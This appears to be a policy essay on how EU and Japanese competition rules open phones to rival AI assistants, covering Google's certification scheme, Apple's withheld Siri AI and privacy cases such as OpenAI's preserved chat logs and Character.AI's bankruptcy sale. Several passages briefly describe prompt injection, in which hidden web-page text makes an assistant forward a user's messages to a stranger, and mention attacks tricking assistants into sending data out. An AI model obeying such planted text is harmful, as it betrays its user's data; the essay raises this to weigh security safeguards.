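The final wording is looser than the draft, which required Google to let outside apps use the same privileged programming interfaces as AICore, or equivalent ones. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary that compares the two versions, says the final measures require "the same functionalities" but exclude those available only to internal components of the operating system. The effect of this exclusion depends on what Google classes as internal. The commentary also says that outsiders can test a documented interface directly, whereas the Commission will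 have to establish by experiment whether rivals get equal treatment. This may be manageable for on-device models, since a developer could run an open-weight model of about Gemini Nano's size and compare the two models' speed and how often Android shuts each one down.

Even on equal terms, a local model is limited by the phone's hardware. A recent high-end phone reads its memory at roughly 70 GB per second, so a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, could produce at most about 17 tokens per second. It would also take up 4 GB of memory that other apps need. Many people with a local model would do better to run it on a computer at home and control it from the phone. Access to apps would then matter more to them than these two features.

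Neither feature lets a user change the model inside Gemini. The order allows another assistant to work alongside Gemini, with its own harness and model. This is probably more useful than being able to swap Gemini's model, because it avoids mismatched prompts.

### The certification scheme

The Commission makes an exception for five of the features because it considers them sensitive. Google may limit these to assistants that meet objective and non-discriminatory standards of privacy, security and integrity, but may not add commercial conditions. It must publish draft terms for consultation by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks. An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". Services that are not AI assistants have a separate process.

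In the passages that Wolters Kluwer quotes, the measures allow Google to require that an assistant have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what the user wants, and that it be adequately hardened against the main risks of agents. Google may also require the developer to keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring the assistant's resilience.

Developers can apply to Google or to an independent "trusted certification authority". Google approves these authorities, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a qualified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause users serious and immediate harm. The commentary objects that the measures set no clear standard for this evidence. It compares this power to how Google already disables apps remotely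 through Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, which has a record of false alarms.

For these five features, the order is closer to offering a choice from a list than to allowing free substitution. Unlike with an ordinary list, Google has to publish its criteria, meet a deadline for each decision and accept certificates from other bodies.

### Does certification contradict the Apple decision?

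Most of the restricted features let an assistant gather information and act on it. Wolters Kluwer's commentary argues that the scheme therefore returns to Google much of the control that the DMA was supposed to remove. Until a rival assistant obtains its certificate, it can respond to its wake word but can't match Gemini at carrying out tasks for the user.

The Commission took a much stricter view in March 2025, when it specified how Apple must open the iPhone's operating system to connected devices such as headphones and smartwatches. It wrote that the choice of who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It rejected case-by-case examination of applicants and read "integrity" narrowly, noting that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as separate grounds for restricting access. Apple could not refuse companies on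 the grounds that it distrusted them, since nobody outside Apple could verify such a judgement. Several of the Android conditions, such as whether a developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities, look much like tests of trust.

The commentary's preferred explanation for the change is that the Commission now sees agents as a different kind of risk. There is good reason to see them that way. A pair of headphones does a few fixed things, while an assistant with screen automation can do nearly anything its user can do in an app, including making payments, deleting data and sending messages. It also reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to *prompt injection*, hidden text that the assistant mistakes for its user's instructions. A malicious web page can therefore turn an assistant against its user even if the developer is honest and competent. Checking the developer's identity would not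 catch this, so it makes sense to test how the assistant behaves.

Before the final decision, EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, criticized the Commission for designing its measures around chat assistants, with no way to revise access as assistants became more autonomous. It proposed open access at the level of ordinary apps, with deeper access requiring certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The final scheme has similar tiers, but Google writes the detailed terms. Timing is a practical difficulty for EPICENTER's version, because most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties apply only from December 2027, four months after Google's main deadline.

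Although the added risk is a strong reason to test agents, it does much less to justify letting Google write the test, because Google makes the assistant that the applicants want to displace. Independent certifiers reduce this conflict of interest, and public criteria would help too. Outsiders will also see less of Google's progress than they would have under the draft measures. The draft required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. Under the final measures, Google must do this automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for other reports only when the Commission asks. A small developer may therefore not learn that a feature is late or defective until trying to use it.

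### An assistant built at home

Someone could run an open-weight model on a home computer and use an open-source app to connect it to an Android phone's features. Even without a certificate, this assistant could answer to its own wake word, listen, look at the screen and work in the background. It could also run a smaller model on the phone. It could translate a conversation or explain a letter the user holds up to the camera.

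The request "Move my dentist appointment and tell my sister" would be harder. The assistant could probably check the calendar, because Android already lets any app ask for permission to read and change it. But moving the appointment in the dentist's app would require screen automation or structured integration, and sending the text through Google's Messages app would require structured integration. Google may demand a certificate for both methods.

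It is unclear whether this user could apply for one, because Article 6(7) benefits "providers" of services and hardware, which may not include a person who builds an assistant for private use. The conditions are also easier for an organisation to meet. One person can write a security procedure but will struggle to show that anyone else should rely on it. An established open-source project has a better chance of meeting the conditions, and its users would share the benefit.

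Even a successful project might struggle to let users choose their own model. According to Wolters Kluwer, the conditions address risks from the model as well as the agent. If Google certifies a harness together with one model, a user who switches to another may lose access to the restricted features. Certifying the harness alone would let users switch models freely, but it would provide less assurance of safety, because some models are more likely than others to follow hidden instructions. A project could perhaps get several models certified and warn users about the rest.

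Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, write that the order obliges Google to give users a way to bypass certification and grant any app even screen automation. Both work on Android security at Google, and they describe this as a loophole. The Commission's questions and answers do not mention it, so it is unclear what warnings or delays Google could attach. Google has an interest in making the provision sound dangerous, but little reason to invent a duty it would then have to fulfil. If their description is accurate, the bypass is the part of the order that comes closest to letting individuals freely substitute an assistant of their choice.

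The user also has to install the app on the phone. Google is introducing identity checks for developers, including those who distribute apps outside its Play store. In its submission *DMA* (2026), Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) objects that developers must sign a contract, pay a fee and reveal their identity to Google, and it asks the Commission to keep interoperability separate from this programme. European Pirate Party (2026) expects the checks to cover more than 95 percent of certified Android devices outside China. Google announced that the checks would start in four countries outside Europe in September 2026 and extend to other countries from 2027, about when the Android order takes effect.

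Users will still be able to install unregistered apps. OSnews' *Google to introduce overly onerous hoops to prevent “sideloading”* quotes Google's Matthew Forsythe on the steps. The user restarts the phone, waits a day and confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The user can then install apps from unverified developers for a week or indefinitely, with a warning for each. The restart cuts off a scammer watching remotely, and the wait removes the sense of urgency that scammers depend on.

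For someone building an assistant at home, this means a one-day delay. It is a bigger obstacle for a project aimed at ordinary people, many of whom will give up at the first warning. A developer who wants to remain anonymous could still use this route, but would struggle to meet conditions about reputation and obtain a certificate.

Google could attach a similar delay to the bypass for restricted features. The order forbids unnecessary friction, so the Commission might have to decide whether a day's wait is necessary. A single wait would probably stop some fraud with little inconvenience to a determined user, and it seems a better way to address the danger than having no bypass.

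### Google's objections

Kleidermacher and Liderman's most convincing complaint is about ambient data. Google is not allowed to require a certificate for live access to the microphone, camera and screen, yet an app that watches the screen can read many of the same messages as one that searches app data centrally. They warn of unvetted apps with continuous, hidden access. "Hidden" is an overstatement, because the Commission applies the same rules on consent and user awareness to rivals as to Google. Still, consent is weak protection when a scammer is on the phone telling the victim what to press. The Commission does not explain in its summary why it left live access off the restricted list.

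They also object that an independent authority could admit an assistant without oversight by Google or the phone's manufacturer. They want Google to keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation. But if Google approves the authorities and can revoke certificates, it already has considerable oversight. It lacks a veto over each new assistant, which would let it keep out a competitor.

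The argument about timing is stronger, because the European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI only in December 2025, and they do not yet cover the risks specific to agents. DEKRA, a testing company, sees a conflict between the DMA, which opens up devices, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to minimize a device's exposure. Apple (2026), which is also subject to the DMA, told the Commission that the draft would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks", including accidental recording by voice-activated assistants.

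Twelve outside security specialists signed the Google post, though several work for companies that sell testing and certification. The post also cites $442 billion in scam losses in one year. That figure shows fraud is a serious problem, but not how much rival assistants would add to it.

Daring Fireball thinks the most likely result is a different failure, in which Google builds all of these features and no major assistant uses them because they will exist only on Android and only in the EU. It points out that Apple built a way for rival browser engines to run on European iPhones and that nobody has released one. The comparison is less discouraging for local models because an open-source assistant does not need to earn back its costs, but volunteers would still have to write and maintain the Android code.

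The post also suggests that Google might withdraw Gemini's deep integration in Europe so that nobody has it, but expresses doubt that the order permits this. In another scenario, Meta uses data from people's phones to target advertising, which would only replace one platform agent with another.

### The court challenge

Google has challenged the Android decision and a separate order to share search data with rival search engines and chatbots. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reported on 29 September that the case is before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, says the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android" and expose private searches (*Google appeals against EU order to share data*, Hürriyet Daily News).

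Google also asked the court for interim measures, which would suspend an order while the case continues. In The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), a Google spokesperson cites a risk of serious harm as the reason for the request and mentions only Article 6(11), the provision on search data. Google therefore does not appear to have asked for a suspension of the Android order, even though Kleidermacher and Liderman warned in August that the order could cause "irreparable harm" without rigorous safeguards. This may be because Google must start sharing search data in January 2027 but has until August for most of the Android changes.

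No ruling on either order had emerged by early December 2026. A challenge in the EU courts does not automatically suspend a decision, and a full judgment could easily come after the Android deadlines. Unless the court intervenes, Google must publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027. Those terms should show whether a certificate can cover an assistant whose user can change the model.

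## Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from European iPhones

Google brought Gemini to European phones first and received the Commission's detailed instructions afterwards. Apple, which has the same duty to share features with rivals, kept Siri AI off the iPhone in the EU. Almost six months later, European iPhone owners have neither Siri AI nor a rival with comparable access to the phone. The case shows a drawback of any right to substitute. A vendor that must share whatever its own assistant uses can avoid sharing by not releasing the assistant.

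### The announcement and the Commission's reply

Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June 2026 as an entirely new version of Siri. The same day, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that the assistant would not reach iPhones and iPads in the EU that autumn, and gave no later date. European users would not get the app that stores past conversations, the new writing tools, the Siri mode in the camera, or Siri AI on the Apple Watch, which depends on the phone. Developers in the EU could not test Siri AI features in their own iPhone apps. Macs and the Vision Pro headset were unaffected, because the Commission has not designated their operating systems under the DMA.

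Apple argued that the Commission's reading of the law would give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a device, letting it read and send messages, buy things, open files and act in any app without the user watching. It cited research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. That danger is real, but "nearly unlimited" looks exaggerated because the Android order five weeks later let Google require a certificate before an assistant operates other apps or searches their data.

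The Commission blamed Apple. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from releasing new products and that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption. He compared the Commission to a police officer who would not exempt a driver from the speed limit. In a later statement, which Daring Fireball's Gruber (2026) reproduced in full, Regnier added that an exemption would leave Europeans with no choice of AI agent except Siri AI. This overstates the point, since iPhone owners can already install ChatGPT or Claude as ordinary apps, although those apps don't have the same access to the phone as Siri AI.

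Apple and the Commission disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Apple says it offered to launch Siri AI at once and open access to rivals gradually over 18 months. The Commission says Apple wanted 18 months without the duty to open access. Under either account, Siri AI would have had a head start, lasting until March 2028 if Apple had launched it in Europe with iOS 27 in September.

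The Commission had little room to agree. The DMA allows exemptions on grounds of public health or public security, and a suspension if compliance would threaten a company's economic viability in the EU. Apple's privacy concerns do not obviously fit either provision. Still, the Commission gave Google until August 2027 to open most of the Android features and let Gemini stay on the market in the meantime. Apple has some reason to complain that it was refused when it asked before launching, while Google launched first and got a year to comply. But Google's deadlines are binding, and Apple was offering software it had not yet built.

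### How the Trusted System Agent could work

That software is the *Trusted System Agent*, a layer between the data on a phone and another company's AI model. According to the Financial Times, quoted in Gruber's 17 August post, Apple first proposed it in November 2025 and wanted assurances from the EU before building it. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that the agent would protect privacy by limiting the data that assistants could access.

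Apple has not published a design, but an intermediary of this kind could handle the request "move my dentist appointment and tell my sister" roughly as follows.

| Step | What the rival assistant asks for | What the intermediary could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the appointment | Calendar entries that mention a dentist | Return one entry and withhold the rest of the calendar |
| Move it | A change to Thursday at three | Show the change to the user, then make it in the booking app |
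| Tell the sister | A text to "my sister" | Look up her number, send the text and report only that it went out |

The intermediary needs access to every request and the data required to answer it. If it ran entirely on the phone and sent Apple no records, Apple would learn nothing about the requests. But Apple would still write the rules, so it could decide which requests are possible, which need the user's approval and which assistants may connect.

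Such an intermediary would limit the damage from prompt injection. Suppose the dentist's web page contains hidden text that tells the assistant to forward the user's messages to a stranger. The intermediary could refuse to hand over messages in bulk, or show the user the unfamiliar recipient before sending anything. It would be less effective against an attack that used ordinary-looking requests, because it could not reliably tell whether they came from the user or the attacker.

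The same limits could make a rival assistant less useful. An assistant that reads the whole calendar may notice that Thursday at three clashes with the journey to a school play, but one that receives a single entry will miss this unless it requests more. The effect on competition therefore depends on whether Siri AI would have to use the same intermediary. Hidden text threatens Siri AI too. Apple may trust its own defences more than anyone else's, but in its 2025 decision on headphones and smartwatches, the Commission rejected distrust of other companies as a reason for refusing access.

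For people who want to run their own model, an intermediary that treated every assistant alike could be better than Android's certificates, which may lapse when the user changes the model. An intermediary checks each request when it arrives, so it could admit a model that nobody has tested. If Apple let any assistant connect, its design would come close to free substitution. But in its response to the draft Android measures, Apple argued for narrower access, calling it a legal error to extend interoperability beyond the uses that a gatekeeper pursues with its own services. On that view, someone whose home-built assistant does something Siri doesn't would have no claim to the access it needs.

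The two sides also disagree about who should take the first risk. By Gruber's account, Apple sent a team with engineers to Brussels and asked whether the finished system would comply. The Commission replied, in effect, that Apple should build it first and that competitors would then give their views. Apple did not want to spend up to two years on a system for the EU alone before learning whether it would comply. A Commission official told the Financial Times that Apple had supplied no details beyond the general concept. Gruber finds Apple more credible because it spoke on the record. Speaking on the record is weak evidence, since a named executive has as much at stake as an unnamed official, and Apple could settle the point by publishing its proposal.

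The law provides ways to resolve this standoff. A gatekeeper may ask the Commission to assess measures it is planning, although the Commission can decline. The Commission can also issue a specification decision, as it did for Android. Its *EU Citizens Q&A* describes "frequent dialogue" with gatekeepers as part of enforcement. In August, *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) reported that the Commission's account in its published questions and answers differs from Apple's claim that the DMA prevents a launch. However, a right to launch is of limited use to Apple if it cannot find out beforehand what would count as compliance.

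### From June to December

After a briefing at Apple's headquarters in June, Gruber thought Siri AI would never reach European iPhones unless one side gave way. The public directed most of its anger at the Commission. Officials told the Financial Times about hundreds of emails from consumers and several death threats against a spokesperson. On 30 June Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that neither side gave details of what they had agreed.

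Siri AI launched elsewhere on 14 September, still in beta. In October Apple introduced HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker, but did not offer it in the EU. Apple added a sentence to the product's small print stating that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward, according to Schwuchow's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026). MobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reported on 2 November that a German journalist had heard at an Apple event that the outlook was more optimistic than this footnote suggested.

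Apple had announced no European release date by early December. MobiFlip guesses spring 2027, with iOS 27.5. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg said in October that a delay of about five months was the best case, as van Genabith (2026) reports in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*.

### Extensions and the choice of chatbot

Apple has meanwhile prepared to offer users a more limited choice. Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT since 2024, and MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) describes a plan to expand this in iOS 27 with a feature called Extensions. Any AI company could add support to its app, and users would choose which app to use for Siri, Writing Tools and Image Playground, Apple's image generator. Apple has a financial reason to do this because it could earn more from AI subscriptions sold through its App Store, according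 to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026).

There is less evidence of what shipped. Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* noted that Apple did not announce the wider feature at its June conference. Mendes's *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (2026) showed that the Siri app in the June beta defaulted to Siri and let users switch to ChatGPT. On release day, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that private code in iOS 27 allows Claude to appear as an extension, as ChatGPT does. The code shows that Apple built support for this, but customers may not be able to use it yet, so ChatGPT is the only outside option that clearly works.

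Even under the full plan, users could only choose from a list. According to MacRumors, an extension answers the requests a user directs to it. It could draft the text to the sister, but nothing in the reported plan gives it Siri AI's access to messages and other apps.

A local model could probably fill the slot only through an app, because the *LanguageModel* protocol does not appear to extend to Siri AI. Someone would have to publish an App Store app that supports Extensions and either runs an open-weight model on the phone or forwards requests to a home computer. The reported plan does not exclude this, but Apple would review the app and could remove it.

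### Japan's side button

Japan's smartphone competition law, which took full effect on 18 December 2025, has already made Apple let iPhone users assign the side button, which normally activates Siri, to another company's voice assistant. Apple added the option in iOS 26.2, released that month, but only for users in Japan.

The change affects how an assistant starts. A rival assistant opened with the button still has only the access of an ordinary app, so it could discuss the dentist appointment aloud but could not by itself text the sister through Apple's Messages app. The assistant can use a local model if the app's developer supports that.

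Japan's law also imposes a broader duty to give rivals equal use of the operating system's functions. The DMA's integrity defence is narrow, whereas Japan's law expressly allows restrictions to protect cybersecurity, users' data or minors if no milder measure would be enough. Apple therefore has more room to refuse deep access in Japan and less reason to withhold a product there. Japanese users have received a modest new choice, much smaller than the one Europeans are waiting for.

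### Whether withholding counts against the duty

Markeviciute (2026), writing for EU Tech Loop with Euronews, observes that a growing number of technology companies delay or withhold features in the EU, and asks what measurable benefit consumers get in return. So far, this duty has brought no such benefit for assistants on European iPhones. The loss is smaller than Apple's announcement implied, however, because a large share of Europeans would have had to wait for Siri AI anyway. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), and the beta does not yet support German and many other languages.

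There are good reasons to see the delay as partly a bargaining move. In September 2025, Apple asked the Commission to have the DMA repealed and replaced (Apple, 2025). Gurman suspects that Apple is counting on frustrated customers to pressure Brussels. MobiFlip argues that Apple could have launched Siri AI without the disputed extras, and links the better mood this autumn to the settlement of a separate dispute over app stores. If security were the only reason for the delay, that settlement should not have made much difference.

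Apple denies this. Its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, told The Verge that the delay was not an effort "to be punitive", according to Gadget Hacks. Withholding Siri AI also costs Apple money, since it cannot sell HomeView in Europe. The Mac provides evidence for both sides. Apple offers Siri AI on European Macs, where owners can already install other assistants and grant them broad access, so it can evidently tolerate that combination there. But Craig Federighi, its head of software, told a US court in 2021 that the Mac had an unacceptable amount of malware, and Apple may see the Mac as an example to avoid.

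Apple has now held back its AI features in the EU twice (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The first delay ended in spring 2025, but another feature, iPhone Mirroring, which lets people operate their phone from a Mac, had still not reached the EU a year after its release elsewhere.

Apple is most likely both bargaining over the timetable and terms and truly unwilling to give rivals direct access. The bargaining is a temporary drawback of the duty, and a regulator that gave up whenever a vendor withheld a product would encourage every gatekeeper to withhold products. Apple's unwillingness to give direct access could last, and it should count against a duty that demands such access when an intermediary would serve users nearly as well.

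Withholding a new feature is also easier than removing one that people already use. Apple could keep Siri AI from Europeans because they had never had it. To escape Japan's rule in the same way, Apple would have had to remove Siri from the side button, and Google would have had to remove Gemini from phones that people already own. A right to substitute would therefore be hardest to evade where it covers functions already in use. For new functions, regulators could reduce the delay by agreeing on the terms of access before launch. In this case, they would have had to give Apple a clear answer about its intermediary in the winter of 2025.

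## Who holds the conversation: court orders, voice recordings and a bankruptcy sale

Apple cites privacy as a reason to keep rival assistants away from a phone's data. People who run local models also cite privacy, arguing that if the model runs on their own machine, no company has a copy of the conversation to sell or hand to a court. In three events since 2025 that test this argument, users had relied on a setting or a promise that stopped protecting them.

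### Deleted chats and 20 million logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. They wanted to examine what ChatGPT had written for users, but OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, declined to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

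The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers who used OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores. Everyone else could avoid the order only if they stopped using the service.

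OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them small news sites. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that the stored chats dated from April to September, that only a small legal and security team could open them, and that it was not giving them to anyone at that time.

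The 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to hand over are a random sample from an earlier period, December 2022 to November 2024, and exclude business and API customers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025)). OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample is at most about one conversation in 500 (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the total). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg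 Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

The harm to any one user is probably small, because OpenAI removes identifying details from the 20 million conversations and they go to the other side's lawyers and experts under court restrictions. But people often identify themselves in what they write. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters used the searches of one 62-year-old woman in Georgia to find her. A long conversation with a chatbot usually contains more clues to who someone is than a list of searches does.

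A local model would have prevented both exposures. A court can still order someone involved in a lawsuit to preserve the chats on their own computer, but the OpenAI orders reached millions of people with no connection to the case because one company held all their conversations. Even without a local model, anyone who deleted a 2023 chat soon after writing it probably kept it out of the sample, but deletion no longer worked in the summer of 2025.

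### The Echo setting that Amazon withdrew

Amazon removed a privacy protection without a court order. Some of its Echo smart speakers had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". When it was on, the speaker transcribed the user's speech and sent Amazon the text instead of the audio. On 14 March 2025 Amazon emailed people who used the setting that it would stop working on 28 March (Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*). The company said it was adding generative AI features that needed the processing power of its cloud.

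Few people lost anything when Amazon removed the setting, because it existed on only three Echo models, in the US, for devices set to English, as BGR notes. Tsai's *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature* quotes Amazon's description, which says that even with the setting on, the speaker sent audio to Amazon's cloud when the user made a call or sent a message.

Users could not keep the old arrangement. Amazon moved those who took no action to another setting, "Don't save recordings", according to *Amazon just killed a vital Alexa privacy feature* (Gülen, 2025). Under this setting, Amazon receives the audio but deletes it after processing. The setting also disables Alexa's voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, so people who wanted that feature had to let Amazon keep their recordings.

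Not sending a recording protects the user better than a company's promise not to save it, because the user must trust the company to delete it. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for years and undermined parents' requests to delete them. Amazon denied breaking the law.

Replacing Alexa's language model with a local one would not have kept these recordings at home, because the speaker sends out the audio before the language model receives any words. The user would also have to replace the speech recognition program with a local one. Amazon does not let Echo owners do this, so in practice they need a different speaker.

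### A voice assistant that stays in the house

Home Assistant, an open-source program that controls lights, heating and other devices from a small computer in the home, is a working alternative. Its voice system has four parts, and the user can replace each one separately. The delays in the table are the project's own figures.

| Part | What it does | Local software | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word | Listens for a phrase such as "Okay Nabu" | microWakeWord, on the speaker itself | Runs continuously |
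| Speech recognition | Turns the command into text | Speech-to-Phrase, for a limited set of commands | Under 1 second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap small computer; about 0.15 seconds on a Pi 5 |
| | | Whisper, for any sentence | About 8 seconds on a Pi 4; under 1 second on an Intel mini PC |
| Model | Works out what the user wants | Built-in sentence matching, or a language model | Matching takes very little time; a language model depends on the computer |
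| Speech output | Reads the reply aloud | Piper | Produces 1.6 seconds of speech per second on a Pi 4 |

The project's own speaker, the Voice Preview Edition, cost $59 when it went on sale in December 2024. It has a physical switch that cuts power to the microphones. The speaker and Home Assistant Green, a small ready-made computer that launched at $99, make a complete system for under $160.

The speaker detects its wake word and sends the command that follows, such as "turn off the kitchen lights", over the home network as audio. Speech-to-Phrase compares the audio with commands it has built from the names of the devices in the house. The sentence matcher then switches off the lights, and Piper confirms it. This takes a second or two and needs no language model or internet connection.

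The same cheap computer could not handle "move my dentist appointment and tell my sister", because Speech-to-Phrase recognizes only the commands it has prepared. An open-ended request needs Whisper, a language model and a faster machine. Even on a recent laptop, a small model needs at least two seconds to produce a 50-token reply, plus the time it takes to read its instructions. Small models also make more mistakes when choosing among many devices, and Home Assistant's documentation recommends giving them access to fewer than 25. Users can limit these problems by having the system try sentence matching first and send only unmatched requests to the model.

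Amazon's reason for sending audio to its cloud is much more convincing for generative AI than for lights and timers. Echo owners who wanted only the simple commands lost a privacy setting to support features they might never use. Moving to Home Assistant, though, means buying and maintaining new equipment, and the name "Preview Edition" indicates that the product is unfinished.

### Character.AI's chats at auction

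Character.AI lets people hold long conversations with AI characters, including fictional friends, romantic partners and supposed therapists. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and looked for a buyer. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), its notice to users, said that its privacy policy still applied and that users could export their data or delete their accounts.

US bankruptcy law gives customers' data some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing on personal information, the court can approve a sale that breaks the policy only after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to examine the sale. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an ombudsman in this case, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. Character.AI replied that its policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company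 to consider an appointment but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm created the day before, as the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without asking for their consent again. Character.AI's privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The company filed the contract on 16 November, and objections to the choice of bidder were due two days later.

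A coalition of 42 attorneys general challenged the plan on 23 November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) counts more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The sale would include chats about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, linked to users' profiles and IP addresses, along with risk scores for users the company had flagged. The proposed terms would let the buyer resell the data and would not require it to honour deletion requests. The coalition cited Character.AI's privacy policy ("we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration") and asked the court to reject these terms, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale, and protect the remaining users.

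When two consumer groups tested a "therapist" character, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The character could not keep that promise because it had no control over the company's servers.

The objections had some effect. Before the auction, Character.AI disclosed that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was backing the bidder (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million, and the final terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies selling data to a data broker. It says that the buyer will continue the service and that chats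 will transfer so that people can keep using their characters, which many users will want. The company also describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but the announcement mentions no binding duty to adult users. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, with completion expected around the end of the month.

Adults who object to the transfer should delete their accounts before the sale closes, because the terms the attorneys general criticised would let the buyer ignore later requests. They can export their data first, but they will still lose the service.

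With a local model, the company would never have had these chats, so they could not have been part of the sale. But regulators would also have had nobody to hold responsible when a character drew a child into a sexual conversation. For the youngest users, that loss of accountability may matter more than the gain in privacy.

### What a local model does not protect

Running the model at home removes one copy of the user's information, but most errands create others. To move the dentist appointment, the assistant has to give the booking site a name and a time. If it searches the web for another dentist, the search engine receives a query that the model wrote, which may include details the user would have left out. The calendar entry is probably on a server that belongs to Google, Apple or an employer. The sister receives the text message, and if she asks her own assistant to summarise it, her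 vendor may receive it too.

However, a local model removes the vendor's copy of the conversation, which is often the most revealing one. The booking site receives only a request for a later appointment, while the user may have told the assistant that they have lost a job and cannot afford the treatment this month.

Keeping everything on one device also makes that device more valuable to a thief, an abusive partner or the police. The log that makes a local assistant easy to inspect also gives anyone else who opens it a detailed record of the user's activity. Disk encryption protects a computer that is switched off, but it does little against malware on a running machine or against attacks that trick the assistant into sending data out, which have already affected OpenClaw users. A phone that backs itself up to the vendor's cloud may upload the conversations that the local model was meant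 to keep private.

The user's messages also contain other people's secrets. If the user's sister writes to him about an illness, a local model keeps her words away from the assistant's vendor, which benefits her even if she doesn't know about it. But she has not agreed to let her brother's computer index everything she writes to him, and visitors have not agreed to a microphone in the kitchen. European data protection law would give her little help because it exempts purely personal or household activities.

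### Cloud inference that outsiders can verify

Apple and Google offer another solution, in which the model runs in a data centre that is designed so that even its operator cannot read the requests. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for tasks too large for an iPhone. Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025. Apple's original design works as follows:

1. **Sealed hardware.** The servers use Apple's own chips and run only software that Apple has signed. They give engineers no remote login and no general-purpose logs that could capture a request. A server processes the request, returns the answer and discards both. It also creates a new disk-encryption key at every restart, so any data left on the disk becomes unreadable.
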